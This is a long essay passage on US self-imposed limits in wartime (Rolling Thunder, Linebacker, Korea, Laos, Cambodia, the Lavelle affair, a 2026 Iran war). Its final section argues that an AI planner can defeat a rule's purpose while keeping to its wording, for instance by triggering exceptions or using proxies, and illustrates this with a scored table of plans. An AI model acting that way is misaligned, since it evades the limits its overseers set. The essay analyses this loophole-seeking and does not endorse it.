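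Intelligence analysts, however, doubted that bombing the fuel system would do much good. They had estimated in December that neither China nor the Soviet Union would actively intervene over it, which weakened one argument for sparing it. But the CIA's *Effect of Destruction of North Vietnamese Petroleum Storage Facilities on the War* (1966), a joint estimate with the Defense Intelligence Agency dated 8 June, predicted that Hanoi would need a costly new system of supply and distribution but could keep men and supplies moving south.

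Johnson had decided in late May to go ahead. Over the following weeks the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, asked him to reconsider, and Dean Rusk, by now Secretary of State, asked him to wait until a Canadian envoy had visited Hanoi. The visit achieved nothing. Washington then ordered the commanders to strike on 24 June. Bad weather delayed the raid by a day, and Washington cancelled it because of a press leak. The aircraft attacked on 29 June.

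The raids hit their targets. The Haiphong depot held about 40 per cent of the country's oil storage capacity and the one near Hanoi held more than 20 per cent, according to The Press' *Haiphong Bombings* (1966), a New Zealand newspaper report. The CIA's *An Appraisal of the Bombing of North Vietnam (Through 14 July 1966)* (1966) found that the raids had destroyed about half of the targeted capacity by 9 July. By 1 August, the Defense Intelligence Agency put the loss at 70 per cent of the large bulk storage, but only 7 per cent of the dispersed storage.

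The dispersed storage mattered more. Thompson writes that North Vietnam had already moved its fuel out of the tank farms and into barrels scattered around the country. The country also needed very little fuel. The CIA's *The Effects of Bombing Petroleum Storage Terminals in North Vietnam* counted a stock of 78,200 tons as 156 days of supply. In August analysts reported that Hanoi was using the attacks to get more aid from China and the Soviet Union. On 12 September the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency reported that they could find no fuel shortages. By then Washington had stopped giving fuel first priority.

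Air Force historians blame the delay, and an attack in early 1965 would probably have caught much more of the fuel in its tanks. But it probably would not have changed much in the South. According to the Pentagon Papers, the forces there needed only a few tons of supplies a day from the North, which a handful of trucks could carry. The June estimate had also predicted that infiltration would continue even if the Americans neutralised all the main depots.

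### Loosening and tightening

After the fuel strikes, the military pressed for more targets. According to the second Pentagon Papers volume on the air war, Admiral Ulysses Grant Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, proposed a long list of them around Hanoi and Haiphong in January 1967, including seven power plants. Johnson gave way in stages. American aircraft attacked the Thai Nguyen steelworks for the first time in March, Haiphong's power plants and two fighter airfields in April, and a power plant one mile from the centre of Hanoi on 19 May. A week later the CIA estimated that the raids had destroyed 87 per cent of the country's generating capacity.

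Washington loosened the limits at some points and tightened them at others. On 9 August 1967, the day a Senate subcommittee opened hearings on the air war, the administration released 16 more targets, six of them inside the 10-mile zone around Hanoi. Ten days later it told Sharp to suspend attacks in that zone from 24 August, and in September it extended the ban indefinitely, though it later allowed exceptions. In November it refused to shrink the zones around Hanoi and Haiphong to 3 and 1.5 nautical miles. On 31 March 1968 Johnson announced a partial halt to the bombing and said he would not seek re-election.

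By then, officials were weighing the limits against other gains and losses. The CIA's *Evaluation of Alternative Programs for Bombing North Vietnam* (June 1967) compared bombing programmes by their effect on infiltration, the American pilots and aircraft that would be lost, and the risk of more pressure from Moscow and Beijing. In such a comparison, the danger of a wider war is more like a penalty than a hard constraint.

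### What the campaign did and cost

American aircraft flew about 55,000 Rolling Thunder sorties in 1965, nearly half of them attacks. By late 1966 they were flying about 12,000 a month. Thompson calculates, however, that of the eight million tons aircraft dropped on South-East Asia during the whole war, more than half fell on South Vietnam and less than one million tons fell on the North. That includes the bombing of the North in 1972, so the Rolling Thunder share was smaller.

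More than 300 F-105s, the Air Force's main fighter-bomber in the campaign, went down over North Vietnam and Laos. doc.surf's *Operation Rolling Thunder*, an online compilation and a weak source, puts the total number of American aircraft shot down at 922. Estimates of the civilians killed in North Vietnam range from 30,000 to 182,000, which is too wide a range to base an argument on either figure. Before the fuel strikes, Sharp had assured Washington that they would cause fewer than 50 civilian casualties. Such care could reduce the deaths in a single raid, but it did not limit the total over three and a half years of bombing.

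Infiltration rose from the equivalent of about three battalions a month in late 1964 to a dozen by late 1965. By 1967 at least 50,000 North Vietnamese regulars were operating in South Vietnam. The bombing may have kept these numbers lower than they would otherwise have been, but it did not stop the flow. North Vietnam put several hundred thousand people to work keeping its transport running, moved traffic by night, and replaced broken bridges with ferries and fords. In May 1967 the CIA concluded that the bombing had neither worn down morale nor seriously weakened Hanoi's ability to support the war. The Joint Chiefs blamed the restrictions and went on arguing that heavier bombing would succeed.

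### Did the limits keep China out?

The limits were meant mainly to keep China from openly entering the war, and it never did. Johnson later told his biographer Doris Kearns, whom Rosen quotes, that holding back targets had let him keep control of the war. If China had answered the slow escalation with threats, he said, "we'd have plenty of time to ease off the bombing".

His fear was reasonable given what he knew. In July 1965 the Joint Chiefs wanted to attack the supply routes from China, airfields and missile sites. The CIA thought there was about an even chance that China would respond by sending aircraft from its own bases to fight American ones over North Vietnam. The State Department's analysts thought this more likely than not, and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought it unlikely. In January 1966 George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, warned Johnson that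 continued bombing would probably lead to war with China within six to nine months. He wrote that there was a threshold somewhere, and that the United States would not find it until it had crossed it. He named fuel depots, power stations and airfields among the targets that might provoke Moscow or Beijing.

By the end of 1967 the Americans had bombed all three, and no war with China had followed. This is evidence against the idea that every limit was necessary. But it does not prove that a sudden attack on all of them in 1965 would have been safe, since the slow pace may itself have reassured Beijing. The campaign fits both explanations, because Washington never tried a sudden attack. China also stayed out when President Nixon lifted many of the limits in the Linebacker campaigns of 1972, but by then he had begun a reconciliation with Beijing.

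China did send soldiers, including engineers who repaired railways and anti-aircraft gunners who fired at American aircraft over the North. doc.surf lists 20,000 casualties among Chinese support personnel, a figure that needs better confirmation. As with the Soviet pilots in Korea, their presence did not lead to open war. Beijing was willing to lose men for North Vietnam, so its restraint did not come from indifference. The Chinese troops may also have deterred Washington by making the danger of invading the North harder to dismiss. China had its own reasons for caution, including its quarrel with the Soviet Union and, from 1966, the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution.

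The ban on invading the North probably did more to keep China out than the circles round Hanoi and Haiphong. In the winter of 1965–66 McNamara reported that American officials generally agreed that China would send combat troops to save the North Vietnamese government from destruction. In February 1968 William Bundy, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, reviewed options that included all-out bombing, mining the harbours and an invasion. He expected only an invasion to provoke an unacceptable Chinese or Soviet reaction. These were American judgements about Chinese intentions, and Chinese records would be better evidence. But they match what happened in Korea, where China entered the war as an American army approached its border.

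## Did self-imposed limits lose the Vietnam War?

Officials in Washington knew that the limits would turn some Americans against them. In a late 1964 summary of the problems with slow escalation, quoted by Rosen, William Bundy warned that an in-between course would always provoke people who wanted to settle things quickly and conclusively, as it had in Korea. By the time Saigon fell in April 1975, a great many American officers believed that self-imposed limits had kept their country from fighting at full strength.

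### The case against the limits

In *Strategy for Defeat* (1978), Admiral Sharp, who had directed the air war from Hawaii, argued that the United States could have won early by bombing hard and closing the port of Haiphong, but that civilians in Washington threw the chance away. In his view, gradual escalation gave Hanoi time to build its air defences, scatter its fuel and get used to the bombing, while the open port and the railways from China kept it safely supplied. He also thought each pause made Washington look unsure.

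Harry Summers, an Army colonel, judged the war by Clausewitz's principles in *On Strategy* (1982), which the Army distributed widely and taught to its officers. He concluded that the United States had stayed on the strategic defensive throughout, focusing on guerrillas and nation-building in the South when the real enemy was North Vietnam. Summers blamed the generals as much as the politicians, because the Joint Chiefs had never used their access to Johnson to insist on a declaration of war.

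General Bruce Palmer, who had served under Westmoreland, proposed a different plan in *The 25-Year War* (1984). American troops would have gathered in the north of South Vietnam and cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos, while the South Vietnamese army dealt with the Viet Cong elsewhere. Instead of announcing that it would not invade the North, Washington would have kept Hanoi afraid of a landing on its coast, without ever intending one. Palmer and Sharp agreed that Washington had put its limits in the wrong place, but Palmer would have ruled out strategic bombing of the North, which Sharp thought would win the war.

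Critics of the limits tend to make three claims together: that the limits made the war harder to fight, that the United States would have won without them, and that it did not need them to keep China out. A reader can accept any one of these and reject the others. The first is the easiest to accept, since missiles inside the sanctuaries made the raids more dangerous for American pilots, but it does not by itself show that the limits were a mistake.

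### The bombing of 1972

The critics' best evidence comes from the end of the war. On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. President Nixon's main response was Linebacker, a bombing campaign that ran from May to October. He mined Haiphong and the other ports, bombed the railways from China, and gave commanders much more freedom to choose targets. Laser-guided bombs brought down bridges that had survived years of raids. The invasion stalled, and in October Hanoi dropped its demand that South Vietnam's president leave office before any settlement.

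Nixon then stopped the bombing north of the 20th parallel while diplomats worked on a draft agreement. When the talks broke down in December, he launched Linebacker II, in which B-52s bombed Hanoi and Haiphong from the 18th to the 29th. The US lost 15 of the bombers, and by Hanoi's count more than 1,600 civilians died. The parties signed an agreement in Paris on 27 January 1973. Sharp and many airmen believed that 11 days of bombing had secured the agreement that more than three years of Rolling Thunder had failed to produce.

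The political scientist Robert Pape gives a different explanation in *Bombing to Win* (1996). During Rolling Thunder, the Communist forces in the South fought mostly as guerrillas and needed so little from the North that no amount of bombing could have cut off enough supplies to stop them. The army that invaded in 1972 needed large amounts of fuel and shells, which came down roads and railways that aircraft could cut. Pape argues that the methods of 1972 would have failed in 1965, even without the limits on bombing around Hanoi.

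Johnson and Nixon also had different aims, as the Air Force historian Mark Clodfelter points out in *The Limits of Air Power* (1989). Johnson wanted Hanoi to abandon its war and accept an independent, non-Communist South. By 1972 Nixon mainly wanted to bring home the remaining American troops and prisoners without an immediate collapse in Saigon. Hanoi could agree to that without giving up its larger goal. The January 1973 agreement was close to the October draft and left North Vietnamese troops in the South. Hanoi's army took Saigon 27 months later. Linebacker II was partly meant to reassure South Vietnam's president, who had rejected the October terms.

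Diplomacy had changed as well. Nixon had visited Beijing in February 1972, and Soviet leaders received him in Moscow two weeks after he mined Haiphong, even though American bombs had damaged Soviet ships there in April. Both governments now had something to lose from a quarrel with Washington, and Johnson could not have counted on that in 1965. Nixon also kept some limits. He sent no troops into the North, used no nuclear weapons, kept a buffer along the Chinese border, and did not target the dikes that protected the Red River delta.

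Sharp could answer Pape that a sudden shock in 1965 might have broken Hanoi's will, regardless of what supplies its troops needed. No one can rule this out, but Hanoi kept fighting after it lost most of its electricity in 1967, and it came through both Linebacker campaigns without giving up the South. Rosen, a severe critic of Johnson's methods, also judges that the full bombing effort the military recommended would not have ended the war on terms favorable to the United States.

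### The ground war that no one tried

Palmer's plan is harder to dismiss because it would have required lifting a different limit, the ban on sending large American ground forces into Laos. The nearest thing to a test came in February 1971, when South Vietnamese troops attacked the trail with American air support and withdrew within weeks after heavy losses. That is weak evidence of what several American divisions could have done over several years. Troops would still have had to hold Palmer's line for a long time in difficult country, and the line would not have given South Vietnam a government that its own people would defend.

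Jeffrey Kimball, a historian who thinks the war was unwinnable, calls the story that politicians threw away a victory a "stab-in-the-back legend", after the German myth about the defeat of 1918. The label fits the popular version, in which blameless soldiers lost only because civilians betrayed them, but it fits Summers less well because he also blamed the generals. The story could be comforting and still be true, so the label does not settle whether Palmer's line would have held.

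In *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979), Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts argue that successive presidents kept the limits because withdrawal and all-out war both seemed too damaging. In their account, each president did roughly the minimum he thought necessary to avoid losing, usually with few illusions that it would win the war. If they are right, the limits accurately reflected how much Vietnam mattered to the United States, and Hanoi was correct to conclude that it could outlast the Americans, because it was fighting for its central national aim. Heavier bombing would have hurt Hanoi more without making the South any more important to American voters.

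### Would China have stayed out?

The raids of 1966 and 1967 had already suggested that Washington was too cautious about targets. The historian Chen Jian, who worked from Chinese sources, provides better evidence of what Beijing intended. He found that Chinese and North Vietnamese military leaders agreed in June 1965 that the Vietnamese would do the fighting themselves, with Chinese help, as long as the Americans only bombed the North. If American troops invaded, China would send its own army. China backed this commitment with support troops, about 320,000 of whom served in North Vietnam by Chen's count.

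The agreement matches what American officials guessed without seeing it, that invading North Vietnam was far more dangerous than bombing another power station, although Beijing might have hesitated to keep its promise. Palmer seems to have accepted that an invasion was too dangerous, as he wanted Hanoi to fear a landing that would never take place. But his bluff was risky, because Beijing would have been watching the same preparations and could have moved its army into North Vietnam before learning that the Americans were not coming.

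### Rosen's complaint

Rosen criticizes the theory of limited war on different grounds. He accepts that wars need limits and says that avoiding a nuclear war was unquestionably necessary, but he objects that Osgood and Schelling wrote about bargaining and said almost nothing about fighting. Schelling stated openly that his theory was not concerned with the efficient application of violence. Rosen argues that officials who had learned about war from such books considered what a military move would signal and neglected its practical effects.

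He finds that the habit grew as the stakes rose. In 1961 and 1962, when few Americans were in Vietnam, President Kennedy's advisers discussed night patrols and the misuse of air power in some detail. By February 1964 the State Department was recommending sending 12 fighters to Thailand as a signal, although the embassy in Laos thought they would have no significant effect on infiltration. In March 1965 McNaughton tried to replace the Marines bound for Da Nang with a lighter airborne brigade, apparently because the Marines' heavy equipment would make them look as if they had come to stay. That month the ambassador in Saigon, Maxwell Taylor, asked what the arriving troops were supposed to do. Washington did not answer him before authorising 82,000 troops within a month.

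Johnson's government never gave its commander, Westmoreland, a clear mission, and for several years it set no ceiling on his forces. Instead it supervised details. By 1968 Westmoreland needed special permission to fire anti-personnel shells from the guns defending Khe Sanh, a besieged Marine base inside South Vietnam. But in one of Rosen's examples, a firm limit did some good. When Johnson finally refused to go beyond 525,000 troops, because more would have meant calling up the reserves, Westmoreland knew how many he could have and began preparing the South Vietnamese to take over the fighting. Rosen partly credits that programme with the defeat of the 1972 invasion.

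Some of the worst mistakes had little to do with Washington. Westmoreland relied on large sweeps, which the enemy could usually see coming and avoid by scattering into the jungle. No change to the bombing rules would have helped the Army find them there. He had urged the South Vietnamese to use small units in 1964, but two Viet Cong regiments destroyed many of those units one by one. He never again recommended the method on a large scale, though by 1967 American helicopters and aircraft could have rescued a patrol in trouble. Even in 1968, when the Communists came out to attack the cities and lost 291,000 men, they found 298,000 replacements.

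Summers made a related charge against the theorists, that by the early 1960s Army doctrine had stopped defining limited war by its political objectives and had begun to define it by its means, as a way of keeping a conflict from becoming nuclear. Cannon, an Army major writing in 1989, grants in *The Development of the American Theory of Limited War, 1945-63* that this is partly true but denies that the theorists were grossly in error. He opens with Osgood's warning that one war is a poor test of any strategy, because the same strategy might turn out differently in other circumstances. The warning is a little convenient for Osgood, whose theory had just failed its most important test, but it applies equally to anyone who treats Linebacker as proof of what bombing can do.

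### From Weinberger to Hegseth

Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, drew on the lessons of Vietnam to set tests for sending troops into combat in November 1984, a year after a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut. He said the United States should fight only for vital interests, with the clear intention of winning, and for defined political and military objectives. It should keep checking that its forces matched those objectives, have reasonable assurance of support from the public and Congress, and fight only as a last resort. Colin Powell, who had been Weinberger's military assistant and later chaired the Joint Chiefs, asked similar questions in 1992. He also asked what would happen after the fighting, and he became known for insisting on decisive force.

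Neither man ruled out limited war. Weinberger said the United States should not hesitate to send a limited force if that was enough to achieve the objective. His tests would have stopped a president from starting a war he was unwilling to fight properly. The tests are closer to Rosen's demand for clear missions than to Sharp's demand for more targets.

The United States also limited itself in the 1991 Gulf War, which seemed to prove the doctrine right. President George H. W. Bush promised that American troops would not have to fight with one hand tied behind their back, and the coalition bombed Baghdad from the first night. But Bush's aim was to free Kuwait, and he stopped after 100 hours of ground fighting, leaving Saddam Hussein in power. Washington also pressed Israel to stay out while Iraqi missiles were hitting Israeli cities, because it feared losing its Arab partners. After American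 bombs killed hundreds of civilians in a Baghdad shelter on 13 February, commanders sharply restricted strikes on the capital. The coalition won quickly because it used a very large force for a modest purpose, in open desert, against an army that no great power supported.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave a speech promising a campaign with "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement". *Hegseth Makes Shocking Admission on How Iran Strikes Are Operating*, in The New Republic, a magazine hostile to the administration, quotes the speech at length and treats the remark as contempt for any check on targets. Hegseth did not name the rules he meant. Some may have been political limits, and others may have implemented the law of war.

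A strike on the first day killed at least 175 people at a girls' primary school in Minab, according to early counts. Satellite images suggested that the building had once belonged to the naval base next door, but that a wall separated the two by 2016. If an old map caused the strike, looser rules were not the main reason, though a stricter check on targets might have caught the mistake.

The war has had limits despite Hegseth's language. The United States has used no nuclear weapons, and it has repeatedly stopped short of what it threatened. In early April President Trump threatened Iran's power plants and bridges, and then its whole civilisation, before accepting a two-week ceasefire. In June American forces hit targets on the Iranian coast after an attack on a commercial ship, and the two governments then agreed to stop again (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New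 Round of Airstrikes*). That truce collapsed on 8 July. By late October the United States was reducing its forces in the region while indirect talks continued (CBS News, *U.S. reduces troop footprint in Mideast as indirect talks with Iran continue*).

Washington has since relied mainly on a naval blockade, which had redirected 163 commercial ships by 3 December. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* quotes Trump's boast that the blockade was working "without even using major force". He was presenting a self-imposed limit on means as a strength.

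On 10 November Hegseth claimed a "historic military victory" in the war, with more than 13,000 targets struck and Iran's navy sunk, according to the tabloid Radar Online's *Pete Hegseth Claims Trump 'Kicked Their Teeth In' With 'Historic Military Victory'* (2026). An Egyptian report, Sada El-Balad's *محاولة إقالتي عبثية*, says he rejected comparisons with Vietnam because the United States has not suffered losses on that scale. He is right about the losses, which Trump put at 18 American dead.

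The political results are much weaker. *US forces will be 'hanging around' Middle East after Iran ceasefire* (Noury, 2026) described Iran in April as defiant despite the damage Washington claimed. CBS News' *Iranian official rules out U.N. inspections of damaged nuclear sites* reports that in mid-November Iran was still refusing to let inspectors into its bombed nuclear sites until the war had permanently ended, and that its Houthi allies in Yemen were tightening their hold on the strait at the mouth of the Red Sea. In early December Iran was claiming that tankers still struck mines in the Strait of Hormuz despite American air cover.

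The administration would have struggled to pass Weinberger's test of clear objectives. In the first days Trump gave reporters several different aims for the war and said it would last anywhere from two or three days to five weeks. Madhani (2026) reported in *Amid US military actions, White House struggles to explain how Iran war* on 11 March that Hegseth said it was up to Trump whether this was the beginning, the middle or the end. Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s conflicting statements, evasions drain lawmakers’ patience, support* that by July senators were complaining of shifting rationales and a missing strategy. Outsiders do not know which rules Hegseth relaxed, so the war is a rough test at best. But it has lasted more than nine months under a government that advertised its lack of restraint, and in November Trump was still saying he wanted "total victory, not a 93 percent victory".

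### Which of the critics' claims stands?

The evidence supports the claim that the limits in Vietnam hurt the war effort, but not that lifting them would have won the war. The comparison with 1972 counts against Sharp's version of the argument, while Palmer's remains a reasonable plan that no one tried. On China, the critics are right about most of the bombing targets and probably wrong about the ban on invading the North. Occupying the North was the most direct way to stop it from supplying the war, but also the step most likely to bring in the Chinese army.

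## How do armies get around a limit without openly breaking it?

Commanders and governments that could not lift a limit, or did not want to lift it publicly, have often worked around it in four main ways. Some redefined an act so that the ban no longer covered it, and some used a permitted exception as a pretext. Others had an ally or proxy do what their own forces were not allowed to do, or falsified the record so that anyone who checked it would find no breach.

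### Chasing aircraft into Manchuria

The United States said in a statement that the UN Security Council (1950) circulated on 23 August that its orders "strictly prohibit" aircraft over Korea from crossing into neighbouring territory. Washington wanted the ban to keep China and the Soviet Union out of the war. After its aircraft mistakenly attacked a Soviet airfield that October, it apologised, offered to pay damages and relieved the commander of the air group, according to the State Department (1950).

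Enemy pilots used the ban to escape into Manchuria after attacks, including those on the crews bombing the Yalu bridges. Korean War Online recounts that the Joint Chiefs favoured letting American pilots follow their attackers six or eight miles into Manchuria. This "hot pursuit" would have treated the crossing as the end of a battle that began in Korea, rather than as an attack on China. George Marshall, the defence secretary, approved the idea and later testified that Truman and Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, agreed with him.

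Washington asked its allies about the plan before acting, and shelved it after they unanimously opposed it. On 16 November a French diplomat called at the State Department to ask whether the United States was consulting France or merely informing it. Johnson's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1950) records that the French were worried about a decision made without the United Nations. Canada had warned that crossing the border would need the UN's prior and specific authority, according to the University of Toronto's *Canada Aims to Avoid General War*.

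Also on 16 November, Truman publicly assured China that the United States had never had "any intention to carry hostilities into China". His officials could have reconciled that promise with hot pursuit only by arguing that a chase of a few miles did not count. The Joint Chiefs paid close attention to such wording. They did not object to a French proposal to spare the Yalu power stations except in case of "military necessity", a phrase the Army's historian calls extremely elastic. But they opposed a resolution calling the Chinese border "inviolate", because it left no room for exceptions.

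In *Sabres over MiG Alley* (2005), the historian Kenneth Werrell describes American fighter pilots who later admitted that they had crossed the Yalu anyway to hunt for MiGs, sometimes with their commanders' knowledge.

### Is hot pursuit on land lawful?

The term "hot pursuit" comes from the law of the sea. If a foreign ship breaks a coastal state's laws, the state may chase it onto the high seas, provided the chase starts in the state's own waters and continues without a break. The chase must end when the ship enters the territorial waters of its own country or a third one. Hot pursuit across a land border enters another state's territory, where the maritime right would end, so the maritime rule is a poor analogy for justifying it.

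Self-defence is the better argument for pursuit on land. An attacker who escapes over a border can rest, rearm and attack again, and a neutral state has a duty not to let either side use its territory as a base. The argument was unusually strong in Korea because the airfields belonged to China, whose army was already fighting there.

The UN Charter forbids force on another state's territory except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and a fleeing enemy may not pose the immediate danger that self-defence requires. No general treaty grants a right to pursue an enemy across a land border. Governments that wanted this right have negotiated it, as the United States and Mexico did in 1882 for troops chasing Apache raiders across their border. In 1985 the Security Council rejected South Africa's practice of "hot pursuit" into Botswana and other neighbours.

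Under a broader argument, a state attacked from another country's territory may use force there if the host government is "unwilling or unable" to stop the attackers. John Stevenson, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the American invasion of Cambodia in 1970 in roughly these terms, and the United States used the argument again for its strikes in Syria in 2014. Supporters say that without it, a state would have no lawful remedy against an armed group that its host was too weak to control. Critics answer that the test is not in the UN Charter and that the government wanting to attack judges whether the host has failed. In 2005 the International Court of Justice rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence in Congo because Congo was not responsible for the rebel attacks, but it left open whether a large enough attack by irregulars could justify force.

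Hot pursuit has little legal standing as a separate right on land. The "unwilling or unable" argument has more support but remains disputed. It also cannot easily justify a secret campaign, because the UN Charter requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council immediately. Even a legal right to cross a border would not remove a political limit on doing so. In 1950, for example, the allies objected mainly to a wider war and to Washington deciding on its own.

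### Laos

In 1962 fourteen nations signed an agreement at Geneva that set up a neutral coalition government in Laos and ordered all foreign military personnel out. They hoped to keep the country as a buffer between its neighbours. The American advisory group of about 750 people left promptly. No more than 40 of the 7,000 North Vietnamese troops went home, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Barrel Roll* (2006). Hanoi denied that the rest were there and kept using the Ho Chi Minh Trail. By 1969 it had up to 70,000 troops in Laos.

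President Kennedy chose to respond covertly, and the United States fought much of its war in Laos through other people. The agreement ruled out an American military command, so the ambassador ran the war. The CIA trained and supplied an army of Hmong hill tribesmen, which had 40,000 soldiers by 1968, and flew in their equipment on its own airline, Air America. American airmen put on civilian clothes and joined the embassy as extra "attachés". From October 1965, South Vietnamese patrols went into southern Laos to find targets on the trail. US Army soldiers trained and led these patrols, according to an Air Force history published by the Department of Defense.

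The United States justified its flights over Laos with an exception for returning fire. If reporters asked, Air Force press officers were ready to say that the United States was flying reconnaissance with armed escorts, which could shoot back if fired upon. At the peak in 1969, American aircraft were flying 300 strike sorties a day over northern Laos, far too many to pass for escort duty. Newspapers reported the war from time to time, but the government admitted the bombing only in March 1970. Even then, President Nixon claimed in his statement that no American stationed in Laos had ever died in ground combat, although about 27 had died there in the previous year.

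Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, argued that three administrations had kept the war in Laos secret because each wanted to keep it limited. He thought an open admission might have wrecked what remained of the Geneva agreement and given Hanoi a pretext to send more troops. This defence is serious, and it fits Carson's theory of why the air war over Korea stayed hidden. But secrecy protected only the appearance of neutrality. Laos still became one of the main battlefields, which the agreement was supposed to prevent.

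### Cambodia

Cambodia was also officially neutral, and its ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, allowed North Vietnamese and Viet Cong troops to keep bases near the South Vietnamese border. American ground troops could not attack them there. On 18 March 1969 Nixon began bombing the bases with B-52s. Over the next 15 months the bombers dropped 120,578 tons on Cambodia, according to an Air Force history cited in *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later* (Clodfelter, 2026).

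The Air Force hid its raids on Cambodia by keeping two sets of records. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia*, crews took off for targets in South Vietnam and received new directions in flight to targets across the border. Staff then destroyed the records of the real strikes and filed reports giving the original targets. Selected officials learned the truth through private channels. American Heritage recounts that Major Hal Knight, who worked at a radar site that guided the bombers, burned the incriminating papers and telephoned Saigon to say "The ball game is over". The civilian head of the Air Force did not know about the raids. According to TIME's *The World*, Melvin Laird, Nixon's first defence secretary, denied ordering any falsification until a Senate committee released a November 1969 memorandum showing he had approved it.

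The enemy knew who was bombing it, but Hanoi could not complain because it denied having troops in Cambodia. The false reports therefore mainly deceived Congress and the American public. When the Senate questioned Kissinger in 1973, he tried instead to redefine the bombing, saying it was "not a bombing of Cambodia" but of North Vietnamese in Cambodia. The Intercept (2023) reports that American military records and eyewitnesses contradict him. His distinction would also have made little difference to Cambodian villagers living near the bases.

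In April 1970, after Cambodian officials overthrew Sihanouk, Nixon openly sent American and South Vietnamese troops against the bases. He told the public this was not an invasion, because North Vietnamese forces controlled the areas under attack. He also promised to withdraw the Americans by the end of June, and did.

Congress responded with its own limit. Senators John Sherman Cooper and Frank Church wanted to stop the United States from sliding into another ground war, so they proposed cutting off money for American operations in Cambodia. A weaker version, which became law in January 1971, barred spending on American ground combat troops in Cambodia or on American advisers to the Cambodian army. An earlier measure had barred money for ground combat troops in Laos.

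Neither law stopped aircraft or other countries' soldiers. American helicopters and bombers supported the South Vietnamese attack on the trail in February 1971, but no American ground troops or advisers accompanied it. American bombing of Cambodia continued for another two and a half years. It is debatable whether this was evasion, because the Senate's original text had restricted air support for Cambodian forces, and Congress dropped that clause to get the bill passed. In 1973 Congress banned money for combat "in or over or from off the shores of" all four countries of the war, and the bombing stopped on 15 August.

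### General Lavelle's exception

After the 1968 bombing halt, American reconnaissance aircraft kept flying over North Vietnam with fighter escorts. The escorts could carry out "protective reaction" strikes when the enemy threatened the aircraft. By 1971 they could attack any missile or anti-aircraft site south of the 20th parallel "which fires at or is activated against" American aircraft. The exception was meant to protect aircrews without ending the bombing halt.

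General John Lavelle took command of the air war in July 1971. His pilots relied on a headset tone to warn them when a radar locked on. Late that year North Vietnam linked its radars, so missile crews could take tracking data from distant sites and switch on their own radars only at the last moment. These crews shot down two American aircraft this way in December. Lavelle concluded that the warning no longer gave his pilots enough time, and that North Vietnam's defences were now "activated against" every American aircraft that crossed the border.

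Lavelle's superiors encouraged him to use the exception freely. Laird told him it was a bad time to ask for new rules and that he should make maximum use of the authority he had. At a conference in December, an envoy from the Joint Chiefs recommended sending 16 escorts instead of two and promised that nobody would question their aiming points. But when Lavelle bombed a radar at Moc Chau on 5 January 1972, the Chiefs replied that they sympathised, but the raid did not fit the rules and he should not do it again.

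On 23 January, Lavelle's aircraft bombed the runway at Dong Hoi, and the crew radioed that the enemy had not reacted. Lavelle said they could not report "no reaction". He later said he had meant them to report hostile radar, but his deputy told the wing to report enemy fire. The standard form listed missiles, anti-aircraft guns, small arms and enemy fighters as possible reactions, but not radar. The analysts chose guns, and did so again after later raids, while a separate, accurate account of each mission went up the chain of command.

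Sergeant Lonnie Franks, an intelligence specialist on the base, wrote to his senator about the false reports. Investigators found that Lavelle had ordered 28 unauthorised missions, totalling 147 sorties. He lost his command and retired in April 1972. A Senate committee voted 14 to 2 to keep him on the retired list as a major general, two ranks down.

White House recordings later reopened the case. *Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes* (Casey and Casey, 2007) drew attention to a conversation of 3 February 1972 in which Nixon told his ambassador in Saigon that General Creighton Abrams, the American commander there, could hit missile sites, "period". He added, in Clodfelter's transcript, "Do it, but don't say it." *It's a bad rap for him* (Moss and Nichter, 2010) quotes Nixon asking in late 1971 for "any kind of a provocation" and wondering who could prove that the North Vietnamese had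 not fired. In June 1972 Nixon told Kissinger that Lavelle was getting a bad rap, but he then told the press that Lavelle had exceeded his authority.

President Obama asked the Senate to restore Lavelle's rank in 2010, and its armed services committee refused. Congress raised him to lieutenant general in its defence act for 2025. Clodfelter argues that he deserves his fourth star back, because he neither broke the rules nor ordered false reports.

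The tapes show what Nixon wanted more clearly than what Lavelle was permitted to do. Moss and Nichter treat a meeting on 2 February as the moment of decision, but much of what they quote from it is about what commanders could do once the expected North Vietnamese invasion had begun. The order of 3 February was clearer, and about 70 per cent of the disputed strikes followed it, but it came too late to authorise the first three disputed raids. Laird and the Joint Chiefs had earlier encouraged Lavelle without quite giving him permission. The rule covered missile and gun sites, so bombing a runway stretched it even under his reading of "activated against".

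Still, Lavelle does not seem to have ignored limits. He refused to attack 60 tanks his pilots had spotted near the border, because he had authority to hit only air defences. The charge of falsifying records is also weaker than it seemed in 1972, since the accurate reports reached his superiors. The Pentagon's chief lawyer could prove the absence of enemy fire on only one mission, the raid on 23 January.

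### Why an optimising planner ends up at the edge of a rule

Nixon and Lavelle knew that they were stretching a rule. An AI planner can produce the same kinds of plan without intending to deceive anyone, because it searches for the highest-scoring plan that the wording allows. If the most valuable targets lie beyond a limit and the score keeps rising as plans approach it, the best permitted plan will go right up to the limit. AI models have broken constraints outright in experiments, but a planner can also defeat a limit's purpose while following its wording exactly.

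Suppose a government forbids its aircraft to strike within ten miles of a neighbour's border, to avoid drawing the neighbour into the war. The one exception is any missile position activated against its aircraft. The enemy has put a missile battery worth 20 points inside the zone, with a supply depot worth 80 beside it. The planner considers four plans.

| Plan | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
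| Bomb a road just outside the zone | Road worth 50 | 50 |
| Photograph the battery from a distance, with escorts | Photographs worth 5, plus a 10% chance of hitting targets worth 100, minus 2 for expected losses | 13 |
| Photograph it from directly overhead, with escorts | Photographs worth 5, plus a 90% chance of hitting targets worth 100, minus 15 for expected losses | 80 |
| Have an allied militia attack the depot and battery | 70% chance of destroying targets worth 100 | 70 |

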